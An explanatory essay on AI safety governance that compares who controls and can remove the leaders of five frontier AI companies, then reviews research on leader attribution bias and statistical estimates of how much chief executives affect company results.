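# Whether focusing on AI company leaders' personalities helps or hurts AI safety governance

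## Who runs the frontier AI companies, and what focusing on a leader can mean

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is led by Demis Hassabis; Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg; and xAI, led by Elon Musk. All five men are famous, and public argument about AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm, often turns into argument about them.

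Suppose an AI company releases a model over the objections of its own safety staff, and criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The public and regulators could look first at the chief executive and ask whether he knew of the objections and told the truth about them. They could also start with the arrangements around him, asking who owned the company, what incentives it had, whether the board or anyone else could have stopped the release, what internal controls existed, how close the nearest rival was and what the law required. This wider inquiry is called structural scrutiny.

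Either way it helps to know who holds which powers, and on this the five companies differ a good deal.

### Offices, owners and safety frameworks

In an ordinary company, the chief executive runs the business from day to day. A board of directors hires the chief executive, oversees their work and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the board, usually with one vote for each share.

A chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the board that is supposed to supervise him. He can do this without owning most of the company, because a company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. *Elon Musk's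 Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of its votes.

Musk's position is even stronger. SpaceX, his rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its public share offering, states that each Class B share has ten votes and that Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had 85% of all votes before the offering. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that vote, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

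OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public mission that directors must weigh along with shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The form also makes it harder for angry investors to sue directors for putting AI safety ahead of the share price, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). It doesn't affect who gets to be a director, which again depends on the share classes.

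AI companies write their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities they will test their models for, what safeguards they will apply and who decides whether a model is fit for release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The process therefore usually ends in one person's judgement. It is less clear who has the final say over a risky release at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

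### Who can remove the leader

The power to dismiss is a rough guide to how far a leader answers to anybody. This is how it stands in late 2026.

| Company | Leader | Who can remove the leader | Who chooses those people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board of OpenAI Group, the commercial company | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director and can replace them at any time | OpenAI |
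| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board with seven seats | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors; the seven co-founders, Amodei included, normally decide the other three | Stokel-Walker; Lichtenberg |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | The management of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's board, and behind it the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held most of the votes | Alphabet's general structure |
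| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, on paper | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Holders of a majority of the Class B votes | Musk holds that majority himself | Miami Herald; SpaceX |

Two rows warrant caution. The Meta percentages come from a press account rather than Meta's own filings, and the Google DeepMind row is inferred from the laboratory's place inside Alphabet rather than taken from a document specifically about Hassabis's post.

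At Meta and SpaceX, looking at the leader and looking at the governance arrangements partly overlap, because the arrangements prevent anyone else from removing or overruling the leader. Musk once argued for less control at Tesla, his car company, where he wanted about 25% of the votes. In 2024 he described that share as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." Hassabis is in nearly the opposite position. He heads one unit of a much larger company, and the people above him can replace him without any change in ownership.

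OpenAI and Anthropic are more complicated, because both have put a body with a public mission above the board.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation under the renamed OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held only 26% of the shares when the change took effect, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it controls the company through special voting rights. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to both. It promised Delaware's that the Foundation would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors (Delaware News, 2025). Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps its control for as long as it holds Class N stock. The Foundation can also fire directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed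 the restructuring closely, describes this right as "non-exclusive", meaning that others hold it too.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. At least on paper, this is a check on the chief executive's decision under the Preparedness Framework.

It is unclear how independent the Foundation is from the company below it. OpenAI lists Altman among the Foundation's directors, and at the restructuring every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also took a seat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on the same terms in September 2026. But David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two business executives whom the Foundation added earlier that year, joined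 both boards. So if the company's directors were reluctant to act against Altman, the Foundation's board, which can replace them, would consist largely of the same people. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back in the job four days later.

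Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, splits control between two special shares. The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no right to any profit, and new share issues cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, and that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose role is to hold Anthropic to its mission. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The current trustees are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard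 physicist, and one seat is empty.

The Trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board.

Could the Trust remove Amodei? It could not do so directly. Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so the Trust would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors may not have the numbers. In October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats on the board was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's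 corporate structure*. (The author, a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the listing, so the tie-break may be gone.)

Even if the Trust fills the seat, its choice might not be final. 凤凰网 reports that for one designated seat of the four, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice, or its removal of a director without cause, and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Most Nasdaq-listed companies would need an independent committee for this. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. SpaceX expects the same exemption because of Musk's votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz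 (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That seems a fair reading, but nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

### Four things people mean by focusing on a leader

People who complain that the AI debate dwells too much on chief executives tend to treat several largely unrelated activities as one.

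Focusing on a leader can mean simply describing their character. In *How to think about the AI gods*, written for executives in October 2026, VandeHei (2026) described three of the leaders: Amodei as the survivalist, Altman as the seller and Hassabis as the scientist. Such a description can be accurate or unfair, but it is not by itself a claim about why any company behaves as it does.

In the same article, VandeHei also explains the companies by the men who run them. He credits Altman's gift for persuasion with turning a nonprofit into a giant on its way to the stock market. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, offered a different explanation in Fortune in May 2026, writing that each of OpenAI's legal forms had collapsed because the company needed so much capital. If Gadinis is right, OpenAI might have grown in much the same way under a less persuasive chief executive, or else it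 would have stayed small and some other company would have become the giant.

Focusing on a leader can go as far as relying on their goodwill as a safeguard. Anthropic does this in its prospectus when it justifies the founders' voting control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An investor or regulator who accepts that reasoning is trusting the seven founders to keep wanting the right things. Bodies meant to check a leader can depend on the same kind of trust. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

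The remaining activity is to attach legal duties to the office. This is a form of role accountability, meaning legal or organisational responsibility that comes with a post and its duties, whatever the holder is like. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The duty binds Altman whenever he votes as a director and would bind a successor in the same seat, and nobody has to judge Altman's honesty to apply it. A statute could place duties on a chief executive in the same way.

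Personality focus treats a leader's character, motives, honesty or private conduct as the main thing that explains or secures AI safety. It is easy to confuse with role accountability, because both can bring a named person before a judge or a Senate committee. But someone can reject personality focus entirely and still want chief executives to face penalties for breaking specific rules.

Most of the disagreement comes down to three positions, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

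Some people think character matters because the leaders of these companies have wide managerial discretion, meaning they have a lot of freedom to choose despite constraints from owners, the law, rivals and their own organisations. On this view, the honesty and judgement of whoever approves a release is itself a safety question.

Others think the interest in leaders' character distracts from structure. Gadinis, for example, writes, "Good intentions are not a governance structure." They argue that any successor would inherit the same investors, competitors and voting rules.

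A third group wants duties to attach to offices. The law or the company's own rules would set in advance what an office holder must do and what happens if they fail. Gadinis also belongs to this group, because he wants senior officers to be accountable when a model crosses a set capability threshold.

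## Leader attribution bias and the experiments behind it

VandeHei credited Altman's persuasiveness with making OpenAI a giant, while Gadinis attributed the company's changes in corporate form to its need for capital. They disagree about how much Altman himself caused. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied whether explanations like VandeHei's overstate a leader's influence, mostly using students and invented companies. Their results are mixed, although people who complain about the fixation on chief executives usually assume the influence is overstated.

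### What counts as bias

Leader attribution bias is the tendency to credit or blame a leader for more of an organisation's results than the leader caused. Suppose an AI company's revenue grows by 100% in a year, and would have grown by 80% under an average chief executive. The leader then accounts for a fifth of the growth. Someone who credits him with most of it is biased, and someone who gives him no credit underestimates his effect. People can therefore talk a lot about a leader, or give him a lot of credit, without being biased.

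It is hard to tell how much a leader affected a company's results because nobody can rerun the year with a different person in charge. Statistical estimates of chief executives' influence are averages over many companies, so they can't show how much one particular executive mattered. Laboratory experiments partly avoid this problem because the experimenter can decide in advance how much the leader matters.

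Blaming leaders can also mean either believing they caused a mistake or holding them answerable for it. A board may hold a chief executive answerable for a subordinate's mistake because that comes with the job, without believing that the executive caused it. This is role accountability, and it doesn't necessarily involve an attribution error.

Several other mistakes are easy to confuse with leader attribution bias. The imagined hospital attack, which followed a release the company's safety staff had opposed, helps distinguish them.

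The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining people's actions by their character while neglecting their situation. For example, an observer might conclude that the chief executive is reckless when his investors had left him little choice. Leader attribution bias is a mistake about who caused an organisation's result, rather than about why a person acted. An observer could wrongly believe that the chief executive alone brought about the release and still accept that he acted out of fear of a rival.

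The halo effect occurs when one impression spreads to unrelated judgements, as when people decide after the attack that the chief executive had always been a poor strategist too. Hindsight bias makes the attack look more predictable than it was on the day of the release, and it can inflate blame on the safety team as easily as on the chief executive. People often scapegoat others knowingly. For example, directors who approved the release may put the blame on the chief executive even though they know he didn't act alone.

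### Essays about Castro

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), one of the best-known demonstrations of the fundamental attribution error, tested how people judge the writer of an essay rather than a leader. In the first experiment, 51 Duke University students read a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The essay either defended or attacked Castro. Some students saw an exam question that let the writer choose a side, while others saw one that assigned it. All then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the opening statement for a college debate.

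| How the writer came to take the side | Estimated attitude, pro-Castro essay | Estimated attitude, anti-Castro essay |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, free choice | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| First experiment, assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Second experiment, free choice | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Second experiment, assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 |

If the students had considered an assigned essay uninformative, they would have given the same estimate whichever side it took, perhaps near 32, their own average score. In the first experiment, their estimates for the two assigned essays differed by 21 points, compared with 42 points for the freely chosen ones. The students allowed for the assignment, but only about half as much as they should have if the assigned essays were in fact uninformative.

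In the second experiment, readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had noticed that the writer was following an instruction. Even having some students write an assigned essay of their own first made no systematic difference.

Jones and Harris considered a possible defence of the students. Someone who can argue fluently for Castro may have some sympathy for him, so even an assigned essay could be weak evidence of its writer's attitude. In a third experiment they therefore used tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation and let listeners hear that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still inferred the speaker's attitude from the assigned speech. Readers' estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay varied widely, though, since some took it nearly at face value and others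 ignored it. Jones and Harris concluded only that people "perhaps do not weight these factors as heavily" as a rational analysis would require.

Researchers have reproduced the effect for more than 30 years, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page on the experiment, although most of their participants were American college students. The students knew about the constraint and still showed the effect. Similarly, a newspaper reader may know that investors and rivals put pressure on an AI company and still treat each release as evidence of its chief executive's character.

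### The romance of leadership

In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich used the title phrase to mean an inflated faith in how much leaders control what happens to their organisations.

Part of their evidence came from archives. They compared attention to leadership, for example in Wall Street Journal coverage of large American companies and in academic work, with how companies or the economy were doing. The press emphasized leadership more when results were unusually good or unusually bad. This is evidence about attention but doesn't establish bias, because leaders might really matter more in extreme years, and the archives contain no measure of what the leaders had caused.

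The other part was three experiments using vignettes, short written descriptions of an organisation's results. According to Bligh and Schyns in *The Romance Lives On* (2007), when the results were very good or very bad, participants were more likely to attribute them to the leader than to subordinates or outside events, although these explanations were equally likely. *The Romance of Leadership* treats this as a way of making sense of events too complicated to follow. Collinson, Jones and Grint (2018), in *'No More Heroes'*, stress that the original argument was aimed at leadership scholars as much as at the public, and complain that later writers have softened it.

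Meindl did not think leaders were irrelevant. He wrote in a later paper, quoted by Bligh and Schyns, that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it."

A weakness of the vignettes is that "equally likely" was only stipulated for an imaginary company. Participants might reasonably believe from experience that very large changes in a company's fortunes tend to start with its leaders. To show that people are making an error, an experimenter needs a situation in which something other than the leader demonstrably drives the result.

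### The illusion of leadership

Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, built one from a coordination game. Each player chooses how much effort to give, and everyone's reward depends partly on the lowest effort that anybody in the group gives. In the version that Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, uses to explain the experiment, a player's payoff amounts to

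100 + 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort),

with effort running from 0 to 100. If everyone gives 100, each player gets 200. If everyone gives nothing, each gets 100. A player who gives 100 while somebody else gives nothing ends up with zero.

Effort is therefore worthwhile only if everyone else makes it too, which is much harder to count on in a large group. Suppose each of the other players has a 90% chance of giving full effort and otherwise gives none. Full effort then has a higher payoff, on average, than no effort if the chance that all the others give full effort is above 50%. That chance is 90% with one partner but only about 39% (0.9⁹) with nine, so a sensible player in the larger group gives up. This can happen even if the larger group's members are no lazier and its leader is no worse.

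Weber and his co-authors had groups play for eight rounds. After the second round, a randomly chosen "leader" from each group used suggestions from the experimenters to give a short speech urging everyone to choose high effort. Effort rose after the speech in both small and large groups. The small groups then succeeded and the large ones failed, as the experimenters had expected from earlier studies.

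Participants rated their leader's ability twice, on a nine-point scale. Just after the speech, leaders of small and large groups got about the same rating. By the end, leaders of small groups were rated almost 1.5 points higher. The leaders had done nothing more in between, and chance had decided who led the small groups, which were easier to lead. In a second experiment, members of large groups voted more often to replace their leader, even though voting to do so cost them a little money.

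This is probably the cleanest evidence for leader attribution bias, because group size, not the leaders, was known to cause the difference in ratings. The leaders did have some influence, since their speeches raised effort for a while. Participants who saw a group fail, and had never seen a group of another size play, also had some reason to think less of its leader, but they gave group size too little weight.

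Weber points to similar behaviour outside the laboratory. The economist Justin Wolfers found that American voters rewarded and punished state governors for economic changes caused by the world oil price, over which governors have almost no control. The pay of oil companies' chief executives also rises and falls with the oil price. The evidence on pay is weaker, since a board might tie pay to profits without believing that the chief executive made the oil price rise.

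### Whether credit to a leader makes a company look better

In 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich tested a prediction of the theory that people romanticise leadership: the same results should look more impressive when a leader seems to have produced them. They gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company. The financial figures were identical for everyone, but one paragraph differed, attributing the company's performance to its leadership, its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation. Students whose version named leadership rated the company as more profitable and less risky.

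Other researchers have cited that experiment nearly 700 times, but hardly anyone had tried to repeat it. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues did so four times in a paper also called *The Romance of Leadership*, published online in 2021. Reviewers approved the design before the team collected any data, so the team could not adjust the analysis afterwards to get a more interesting answer.

Their first study followed the original as closely as possible, with 292 business students. The second gave the same material to 448 working adults. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable advantage for the company whose success the text credited to its leader.

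One partial exception was that, in the pooled samples, people felt more positive about the company in the leadership version (7.38) than in the regulation version (6.88). But the employee version scored almost as high (7.31). If the difference is real, it looks more like a preference for companies that earn their success than a romanticized view of leaders.

The third and fourth studies, with 589 and 594 working adults, compared a male leader, a female leader and market forces as the stated cause of a company's performance, and added companies that were failing. Ratings depended heavily on whether the company had succeeded or failed and hardly at all on who or what the text held responsible. The fourth study required participants to stay on the description for at least a minute, in case people had been clicking past it, and also asked whether they would support the company, invest in it,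 work for it or buy from it. The stated cause still made almost no difference.

The replication wasn't perfect. Meindl and Ehrlich never published their fact sheet, so Hammond and colleagues had to write a new one, about an imaginary drug company. Their first study also fell short of the 400 students they wanted. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the original students may have filled in their forms during a course on leadership, which would have made them think about leaders, and that the moderate successes and failures in the new material may not have needed much explanation. Even so, the new studies had more than 1,900 participants in total, so their result deserves much more weight than that of one experiment with 111.

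The replication undermines the claim that people value a result more highly because a leader achieved it. It leaves open whether people give leaders too much credit, because the text told participants what had caused the company's performance. Participants in the 1985 vignettes and the 2001 coordination game had to judge the cause themselves. Hammond and colleagues say that declaring the whole theory disproved would over-interpret their findings.

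Some research on individual differences also holds up. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Herrmann and Felfe (2009) on people who score high on a questionnaire measuring faith in leadership. These people favoured projects whose leader seemed likely to succeed, even after being told that success didn't depend on the leader.

### Blame and credit

Public argument about AI companies is often about harm, and the experiments suggest that people handle failure differently from success.

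In *Romance of leadership and evaluation of organizational failure*, Hino and Aoki (2013) told participants about an organisational failure caused by either the leadership, the employees or unavoidable outside events. Participants did not necessarily judge the failure itself more harshly when the leadership had caused it, which fits the later replication. But they blamed the leader more when the cause was internal to the organisation than when it was external, and this difference was larger when the victims were customers.

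So people blame leaders somewhat less when they learn that events were beyond anyone's control, but they are less forgiving when employees were at fault. The experiment can't show whether that second reaction is a bias. Participants may have overestimated the leader's role in the employees' mistake, or they may have thought that a leader should answer for the staff. Much public anger at chief executives is ambiguous in the same way.

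Seniority also seems to increase blame more than credit. Bligh and Schyns describe an experiment by Gibson and Schroeder (2003) in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior employees for failures, but gave them no more credit for successes. Observers also assigned less credit and blame to groups than to individuals, even though only the label changed. If a board and a chief executive approve the same release, people may well go easier on the board because it is a group.

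*By chance or by choice?* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2018) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that leaders get too much credit. Participants played in groups of three, in which one member, the leader, secretly chose between two investments on everyone's behalf. The generous choice succeeded 75% of the time but cost the leader 250 units of experimental money, while the selfish one succeeded 25% of the time and cost 50. The other two members learned only whether the investment had succeeded, then estimated how likely it was that the leader had been generous.

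Suppose a member starts out thinking that a generous leader and a selfish one are equally likely. By probability theory, a success should raise the estimated chance that the leader is generous to 75%, and a failure should lower it to 25%. Erkal and colleagues found that, after allowing for a general tendency to neglect starting beliefs, members on average responded to failures about as they should. But they gave leaders too little credit for successes, which they put down to luck. This pattern was the same whether the group or the computer had chosen the leader.

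The effect came mostly from participants who made the selfish choice when it was their turn to lead. Perhaps they found it hard to believe that anyone else would pay to help the group.

This result is compatible with the coordination game's because participants were judging different things. In the coordination game, they rated a leader's ability and could easily overlook the importance of group size. In the investment game, they judged a leader's generosity, and the experimenters had told them the exact odds. People may overestimate what a leader can do while giving the leader little credit for good motives. The public could judge an AI executive in both ways at once, believing that he controls the technology's course and that any good he does is accidental or insincere.

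### Chief executives who believe their press

In the laboratory, the leader's reputation ends with the session. A real chief executive reads the coverage, and it may change how he behaves.

In *Believing One's Own Press* (2004), Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock set out a theory of how chief executives become celebrities and then overconfident. Journalists have to explain why a company is doing well, and a bold chief executive makes a better story than a favourable market. When they publicly credit his actions for the success, he becomes a celebrity. If he believes them, he becomes overconfident about what he has done and what he can do next. He is then likely to persist with the kind of action that made him famous, even after it stops working. The paper is theoretical, so it offers a plausible explanation but doesn't measure how often this happens.

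Hammond and colleagues describe research by Park and Westphal (2013), who combined archival data with surveys and interviews of chief executives and journalists. When white male chief executives talked to reporters about another company's poor results, they were more likely to blame its leader if that leader was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. White male journalists who heard this were then more likely to blame the leader in their reporting. Some of what the public reads about leaders may therefore come from rivals with their own motives.

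If the theory of celebrity holds for AI companies, over-crediting a leader could affect the leader's decisions as well as mislead the audience. A chief executive with the final say over releases, as at OpenAI, might trust his instincts over his safety advisers if he has read for years that those instincts built the company. Flattering coverage could make a company less safe in this way, though nobody has shown that this has happened at OpenAI or elsewhere.

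### From students and games to AI executives

None of these experiments tested how people judge AI executives, so any claim that the public gives Amodei too much credit or Altman too much blame is an extrapolation. There are reasons to expect the bias to be stronger for AI executives than in the experiments, and reasons to expect it to be weaker.

In the vignette experiments, participants attributed outcomes to leaders most strongly when the outcomes were extreme, and people discuss AI in terms of vast wealth and human extinction. Most people also know AI leaders only from a distance. Bligh and Schyns report a suspicion among researchers that distance strengthens the romance of leadership, because strangers can't see the constraints on a leader that close colleagues can. As of 2007, Bligh and Schyns knew of no study that had tested this. Participants in the replication could also ignore the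 paragraph about leadership and look at profits and share prices, but newspaper readers have no comparable figures for judging how safe an AI company is.

However, the people whose judgement matters most for governance are often regulators, legislators and safety researchers, who have more knowledge and time than a student filling in a questionnaire. Meindl and Ehrlich hoped someone would repeat their work with experts who had a stake in getting the answer right.

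AI companies may face a problem like the one in the coordination game. If the overall danger from AI depends largely on the least careful company, each company has less reason to hold back as the number of competitors grows. A chief executive who calls for restraint and fails to get it may be like the large group's leader, whom everyone rated lower for a failure that the group's size had made likely. The analogy is limited because real companies can bargain and governments can change the payoffs.

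AI company leaders also differ far more in actual power than the leaders in these experiments did. Musk controls the votes that could remove him, so observers who hold him responsible for most of what xAI does may be roughly right. The same judgement about Hassabis is more likely to be wrong, because his superiors at Alphabet can overrule or replace him.

Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the hospital case to several groups of people. The harm would stay the same, but the versions would vary in whether the board had the power to stop the release and whether a rival was about to release a similar model. If people blamed the chief executive equally for causing the harm in every version, that would be good evidence that they neglected the structure around him.

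## How much a chief executive changes what a company does

Whether people give AI executives too much credit depends on how much those executives influence their companies. Researchers estimate a chief executive's influence mostly from financial accounts. Their measure, the CEO effect, is the share of differences in company results that is statistically associated with who the chief executive is. Published estimates range from about 4% to nearly 40%, and the disagreement is mostly about method.

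### Splitting up company results

The usual method is variance decomposition. Suppose a company earns 14% on its assets in one year, while the average for all companies over all years is 5%. A researcher could split the 9-point difference like this:

| What the researcher compares | Points |
|---|---|
| Year: companies earned 6% on average that year, against the usual 5% | +1 |
| Industry: companies in this industry usually earn more than others | +2 |
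| Company: this company usually earns more than its industry | +3 |
| Chief executive: the company has earned more under this leader than it usually does | +2 |
| Unexplained | +1 |

The researcher repeats this for every company and year, then calculates how much each component contributes to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The chief executives' share of the variance is called the CEO effect.

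A CEO effect of 16% means that differences between chief executives account for 16% of the variance in company results, not that chief executives produce 16% of profits. The effect is larger than it sounds because variance uses squared distances. The typical gap in results between chief executives is 40% as large as the typical gap between company results overall (the square root of 0.16 is 0.4).

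The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor introduced this approach in 1972, using 20 years of data from 13 industries. They found that leaders made more difference in industries that grow fast or advertise heavily than in commodity industries (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015, *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*). In a typical later result for American companies, from 2007, the year accounted for 4% of the variance in return on assets, the industry for 12%, the company for 19% and the chief executive for 13%, with 52% unexplained. Most estimates of the chief executive's share have been near 15%, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017).

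Quigley and Hambrick wanted to know whether the effect had changed over time. They assembled accounts for 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives from 1950 to 2009. This is how they split the variance in return on sales, which is profit as a share of revenue:

| Source of variance | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
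| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The CEO effect also rose for return on assets and stock market value, and under a second statistical method. Quigley and Hambrick suggest the effect rose because shareholders began to demand bolder strategies, markets became faster and more competitive, and companies had more options, such as moving production abroad. They did not test these explanations.

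If they are right about the trend, chief executives deserved some of the attention that critics blame on the romance of leadership. But attention has not simply followed influence. In *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) counted BusinessWeek covers from 1950 to 2009 and found that the share featuring a single chief executive peaked at nearly 60% in the early 1950s, when the measured CEO effect was at its lowest.

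Estimates of a chief executive's effect depend heavily on whether the researcher enters the company or the chief executive into the analysis first. Their effects on performance overlap, and the overlap is attributed to whichever is entered first. In Quigley and Graffin's data, chief executives account for 18.0% of the variance when entered last, as is customary, and 52.8% when entered first. Entering them last is cautious, but it can attribute to the company what a long-serving founder built.

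### How much of the CEO effect is luck

Imagine a company with four chief executives over twenty years, each serving for five. Its profits are random numbers, so none of the four has any influence. Their averages will still differ, because some will have had luckier years than others. A researcher who compared them would find, on average, a CEO effect of

(4 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 3/19 ≈ 16%.

The formula works because twenty numbers can vary around their average in only 19 independent ways, since the average and any 19 of the numbers determine the last. Similarly, four leaders' averages can differ in three independent ways. Pure noise spreads evenly over all 19, so those three get 3/19 of it. Short tenures make the problem worse. Noise alone would produce a CEO effect of 47% with ten leaders serving two years each, and about 5% with two leaders serving ten years each.

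An ordinary-looking estimate of 16% could therefore arise even if chief executives had no effect. Markus Fitza, a management researcher, made this objection in 2014. Using accounts for about 1,400 large American companies from 1993 to 2012, he found a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number, kept the real companies and the real dates on which leaders changed, and ran the same analysis 100 times. The random data produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

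Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise and obtained 18.0% from real data and 11.0% from random data. They left out chief executives who served only one year, which accounts for most of the difference from Fitza's results. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results, so for random data the formula gives (3,627 − 1,399) / (20,348 − 1), or 10.95%.

They nevertheless thought that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. His random data were all noise, but noise makes up only about half of the variation in real profits, so the illusory CEO effect in real data should be only about half as large. That is roughly 6 percentage points, which leaves about 12 of the original 18. Quigley and Graffin made a similar correction with adjusted R-squared, a standard measure that penalises a statistical model for each extra variable. It gave a CEO effect of 13.0% in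 the real data and zero in the random data. They also used multilevel modelling, which estimates how far leaders' averages differ beyond what yearly noise would produce. That gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

This answers the objection about noise that changes from year to year, but a lot of luck lasts longer. A new chief executive may benefit for years from a product that a predecessor developed. Quigley and Graffin give the opposite example of Mary Barra, who became head of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. They concede that their method can't separate such luck from leadership, but expect it to cancel out, since it can hide a good leader's contribution as easily as make an average leader look good. That reply is weak because, if luck is unrelated to ability, it makes leaders' records differ more on average, which inflates the CEO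 effect.

Fitza (2017) argued in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

Other researchers have moved in the opposite direction. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) proposed comparing each chief executive with the company's condition when they took over, instead of with its average over the whole period. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) illustrates the difference with a company that scores 5 under one leader, 10 under the next and 12 under a third. The company's average is 9, so the traditional method credits the second leader with 1 point. Hambrick and Quigley's method credits that leader with 5, the improvement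 over the first leader's score. Their method produced a CEO effect of 38.5% on return on assets. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed the high figure in a much larger sample.

A replication shows only that the technique reliably produces a large estimate. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, argue that the large estimate is spurious. They used a multilevel model that accounts for how closely one year's results resemble the last, and also rejected Fitza's conclusion that the CEO effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. Their middle position seems the most convincing because their model deals directly with this persistence, which the earlier exchange left unresolved.

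*Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied a harder test by checking whether knowing who the chief executive was improved predictions of results that the model had not already seen. It used 20 years of data on 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives, and found no substantial improvement across close to 100 models. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, an undated seminar paper, argues in response that the useful information is in text, such as executives' biographies and descriptions of their companies. Adding this text raised the share of variance that a model could predict by a modest 3.54 percentage points. Poor prediction doesn't prove a lack of influence, however, because a leader's decisions could matter a lot and still be hard to predict from a name or a CV.

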